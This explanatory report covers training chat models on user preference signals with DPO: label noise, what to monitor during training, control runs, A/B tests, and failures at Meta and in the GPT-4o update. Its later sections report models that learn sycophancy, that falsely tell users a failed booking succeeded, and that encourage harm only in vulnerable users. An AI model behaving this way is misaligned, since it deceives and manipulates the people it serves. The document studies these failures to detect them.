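All three methods favour the wrong letter. Robust DPO's error is four times as strong as ordinary DPO's, while conservative DPO's is weaker. Robust DPO makes the error worse because its correction for label noise turns 40% support into a much lower estimate of the true preference. Something similar may explain why it fell below chance in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

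Separate flip probabilities do not solve this either. Xu and colleagues' predictor uses the average length of the two responses and how much they differ in length, but not which one is longer, so it can learn that people make more mistakes on long letters but not that they favour longer ones. Dr. DPO could make the bias worse, because once the model has learned to prefer longer letters, correct labels in favour of shorter ones look like errors.

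Differences between topics are easier to handle. The developer can relabel a sample from each topic and use a separate flip rate for each, provided the rate stays below 0.5. Flattery is harder to detect because reviewers may enjoy it as much as users do, in which case their labels would confirm the biased ones. Reviewers need explicit instructions to ignore praise and warmth, or a test with a factual answer.

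An uncertain flip rate is a problem for robust DPO even when the errors are random. If the rate is 0.25, as estimated (interval 0.19 to 0.31), and 90% of users prefer letter A, the dataset shows 70% support for it. If the developer sets the rate to 0.19, robust DPO learns a preference of 82%. At 0.31, the corrected preference would have to be 103%, which is impossible, so the margin grows without limit. A value near the bottom of the interval is safer.

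Correcting the labels does not make an old response more useful to the current model. If the model would never write either letter in a pair, a corrected loss still compares the same two letters. Robust DPO may make this worse, because it keeps pushing down rejected responses that are already very unlikely. Ren and Sutherland found that this concentrates probability on the model's most common words. For such pairs, the developer needs new responses as well as better labels.

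## Testing the trained model and recognising failures

A DPO run can go wrong while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The developer therefore needs to track the log-probability of each response separately and test the finished model in ways that don't rely on the training labels.

### What to watch during training

The first things to plot are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, separately. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recorded both while training GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs.

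| Passes through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew by 117, which at $\beta=0.1$ would add 11.7 to the margin and bring the loss almost to zero, but the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61. In a 100-token response, that makes each token about 46% less likely on average. Few developers would make 1,000 passes over the same pairs, but anyone tracking only the margin would have thought training was progressing steadily. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both responses fell to zero under ordinary DPO.

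A fall in the chosen responses' probability can be harmless, but *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) gives a rough idea of when it indicates a problem. It tests 16 DPO settings on a nine-billion-parameter customer-service agent and describes three in detail.

| Training run | DPO-implied reward of chosen responses | Margin | Ranking accuracy | Result on the agent's tasks |
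|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Lost earlier skills on airline and retail tasks |

The run with the highest margin and accuracy seriously damaged the model. Across the 16 settings, the sign of the chosen responses' DPO-implied reward was a better guide than margin or accuracy. The evidence comes from one model on one set of tasks, and a correct tool call has fewer good alternatives than a letter does. A negative reward is therefore a reason to read samples before rejecting the model.

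The same study shows how a problem with prompts can look like a problem with labels. An early version of the agent was trained without the planning instructions it received in use, and its score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Training pairs should contain the same system prompt as the live product.

Ranking accuracy can mislead when some labels are wrong. If the errors are random and the flip rate is 0.25, even a perfect model agrees with only 75% of the stored labels. A training accuracy of 95% therefore means that the model has memorised mistakes. If accuracy also exceeds 75% on held-out pairs with unchecked labels, memorisation can't be the reason, so the errors must follow a pattern that the model has learned, such as users' preference for longer letters. To measure the model's true ranking accuracy, the developer needs held-out pairs with checked labels, from users who contributed nothing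 to the training set.

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Chosen steady or rising, rejected falling | Training is working as intended |
| Both falling, rejected faster | Common, but samples are needed to see what has replaced them |
| Both falling steeply while the margin soars | Too many steps or too high a learning rate |
| Loss near zero within a few steps | An easy clue, such as length or author, gives the label away |
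| Margin stuck near zero | The labels contradict one another, or the learning rate is too low |
| Accuracy rising on training pairs but not on checked ones | The model is memorising errors or learning a bias |

The developer should also have each checkpoint answer the same prompts and track the length of its answers. Tracking length alone can miss other symptoms, though. Over 15 versions of Meta's social chat model, the average response stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens, but Nie and colleagues saw the share of responses with emojis vary widely.

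People still have to read the samples, preferably next to the old model's answers and without knowing which is which. These readers should include speakers of every language the product serves. Meta's model sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English, and its reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. A single average score over all languages could easily have hidden this problem. New training data aimed at it cut the failure rate on a set of hard cases from 75% to 1.5%.

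### Control runs

If the new model performs worse than expected, the developer needs to know whether old responses or wrong labels caused this. The developer can tell which with three comparisons that keep the prompts, the loss and the number of pairs the same.

| Comparison | What changes | What a clear gain means |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses against stored ones, with the same labeller | Who wrote the responses | The stored responses were holding the model back |
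| Checked labels against retry labels, on the same responses | The accuracy of the labels | Wrong labels were holding the model back |
| Retry labels against shuffled labels, on the same responses | Whether the labels carry information | Users' choices taught the model something |

For the first comparison, a reward model trained on the retries has to label both the stored and the fresh responses. The gap in quality within each pair should also be similar across the two sets. Otherwise, pairing the best of eight fresh letters with the worst would give the fresh data an advantage unrelated to where the responses came from.

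The developer shuffles the labels by swapping chosen and rejected in a random half of the pairs. If a model trained on the shuffled labels improves as much as one trained on the real labels, something other than the labels caused the improvement. In one of the studies of mathematics training described earlier, for example, scores rose slightly even when the wrong answer was marked as chosen. Shuffling removes the clue of authorship along with the users' judgement, so pairs whose two answers have different authors also need the control suggested earlier for *DRIFT*, which uses rejected answers that nobody had complained about.

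Suppose a model trained on shuffled labels wins 50% of comparisons against the starting model, one trained on retry labels wins 53%, and one trained on checked labels wins 55%. With the reward model's labels, training on stored responses gives 54% and training on fresh ones gives 61%. Using fresh responses adds seven points, while replacing retry labels with checked ones adds only two, so the developer should spend the budget on sampling fresh responses.

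The two-point difference may also be due to chance. With 1,000 comparisons per model, the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Reliably detecting a two-point gain takes at least 5,000 comparisons per model, plus repeat runs to show how much results vary. People need to judge some of those comparisons, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that model judges often fail to notice when an answer has fixed the user's problem.

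### What a live test adds

Offline tests usually stop after one response to a logged prompt, so they can't show whether the user asks a useful follow-up, gives up or comes back the next day. An A/B test can, because it randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the old one. Any systematic difference in behaviour must then come from the model.

Nie and colleagues usually give each model 10% of traffic and measure the results for a week. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in that week in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the total amount of activity divided by the number of users who were active at all:

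$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with }S_i>0}$$

where $S_i$ is the activity of user $i$. The developer has to read the two together, because depth can rise when people leave. Suppose 50 light users send 10 messages each and 50 heavy users send 50, an average of 30. If the new model drives away half of the light users, the average among those who remain rises to 36.7. Depth has gone up by 22% although nobody is writing more, and only breadth shows the loss.

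A week-long A/B test is too short to reveal slow harm, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. Averages also hide changes in small groups. If 2% of users become 20% less active, total activity falls by only 0.4%. An A/B test measures what people do, so it can't detect a fault that users enjoy.

### Version 12

A live test caught a failure at Meta. For each new version, Nie and colleagues calculate how often a reward model scores its responses higher than those of the previous version. They use two reward models, one trained on conversations from the public product and the other on internal conversations between the model and contractors, researchers and content specialists. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons.

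Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% under the reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% under the internal one. In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses on which the user-traffic reward model's scores were unreliable. The disagreement between the two reward models was visible before any user saw version 12. Emojis had also become much more common, but they can't be the whole explanation, because they had already spiked in the successful version 11.

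The team now treats a large disagreement or an unusually high win rate as a warning. It set a target of 60% and a limit of 65% for the reward model's win rate, though the same report elsewhere gives the limit as 70%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. Version 14 increased breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

### Training for hearts

In version 12, a reward model's score rose while the behaviour it was meant to improve got worse. A failure is harder to notice when users respond exactly as the developer hoped. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but different weights on a reward model that predicts hearts. They then tested all three on live users of Meta's AI chatbot.

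| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both models trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their safety scores fell too. Response length changed by no more than 2%, so checking length would not have revealed these problems.

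Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only 280 more per million messages. The same model produced about 21,000 more responses per million containing "bye". The smaller gain of 9.7% is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

The reward model's score had a correlation of 0.95 with live hearts, measured on model versions that had not been trained to earn hearts. This showed that the score worked as a measurement, but it is weaker evidence that training a model to raise the score would also earn more hearts.

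### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment. It did not publish a test of the ratings alone.

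Offline evaluations and the A/B test were both positive before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Staff who specialised in the model's tone said it felt off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. Its teams later found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

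In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" for the update's sycophancy. A longer A/B test might have helped if users had tired of the flattery. It might also have made the update look even better, since more frequent visits counted in its favour. Vocal users complained within days, but OpenAI restored a version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic.

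### Manipulating the users who are easiest to influence

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what might happen with much stronger optimisation. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to users simulated by language models, collected the users' thumbs up and thumbs down, trained the model on this feedback with KTO, and repeated the cycle.

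In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model started out well behaved but learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

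In the second setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test would probably favour such a model, because the users it harmed gave it better ratings.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% of such users from the original. Adding general safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead.

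These users were artificial, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. The experiments show that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products.

Later work with real users supports part of the argument. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or words and often regretted it.

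In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred less than once in a thousand. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The study therefore supports the premise that some people give high ratings to responses that may harm them, but it did not test whether training on those ratings makes a model target such people.

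### Can a developer use these signals safely?

Some critics would leave user signals out of training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Companies that use these signals reply that they contain information annotators can't supply, and that they can manage the risk. These companies give user signals only a supporting role, test quality and safety separately, and limit how far training can raise the score.

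The best evidence for a low weight comes from Han and colleagues, who cut the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1. This reduced the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4%, and they no longer saw repeated goodbyes, but "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the baseline. The thumbs data in GPT-4o was also an additional signal, so keeping feedback as a secondary signal is not enough if other changes also weaken the main reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, but have not tested this.

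A separate quality score does not necessarily counteract the users' bias either. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Picking by this score barely changed the share of harmful responses, whereas raw thumbs-up data might have raised it.

Independent tests work only if they cover the right fault and can stop a release. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when A/B results are good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the comparison doesn't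 show which change helped. By October, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Williams and colleagues' results suggest testing for manipulation on conversations like those used in training, because general benchmarks may not contain the cues that trigger it. A developer could send the same request from a confident user and from one who seems dependent on the chatbot, then compare the answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most attempts to train the behaviour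 away have mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations, and that rewarding truthful answers can backfire by encouraging subtler deception.

The evidence for Meta's 65% limit is thin. It rests on one failed version and three later ones, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data over the same period. The right limit probably also depends on how accurate the reward model is. And because each version competes only with the one before it, small steps add up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three successive wins of 60% give the third version a 77% win rate against the starting point:

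$$\frac{1.5^3}{1+1.5^3}\approx0.77$$

A developer who adopts such a limit should therefore also compare each new model with a much older one.
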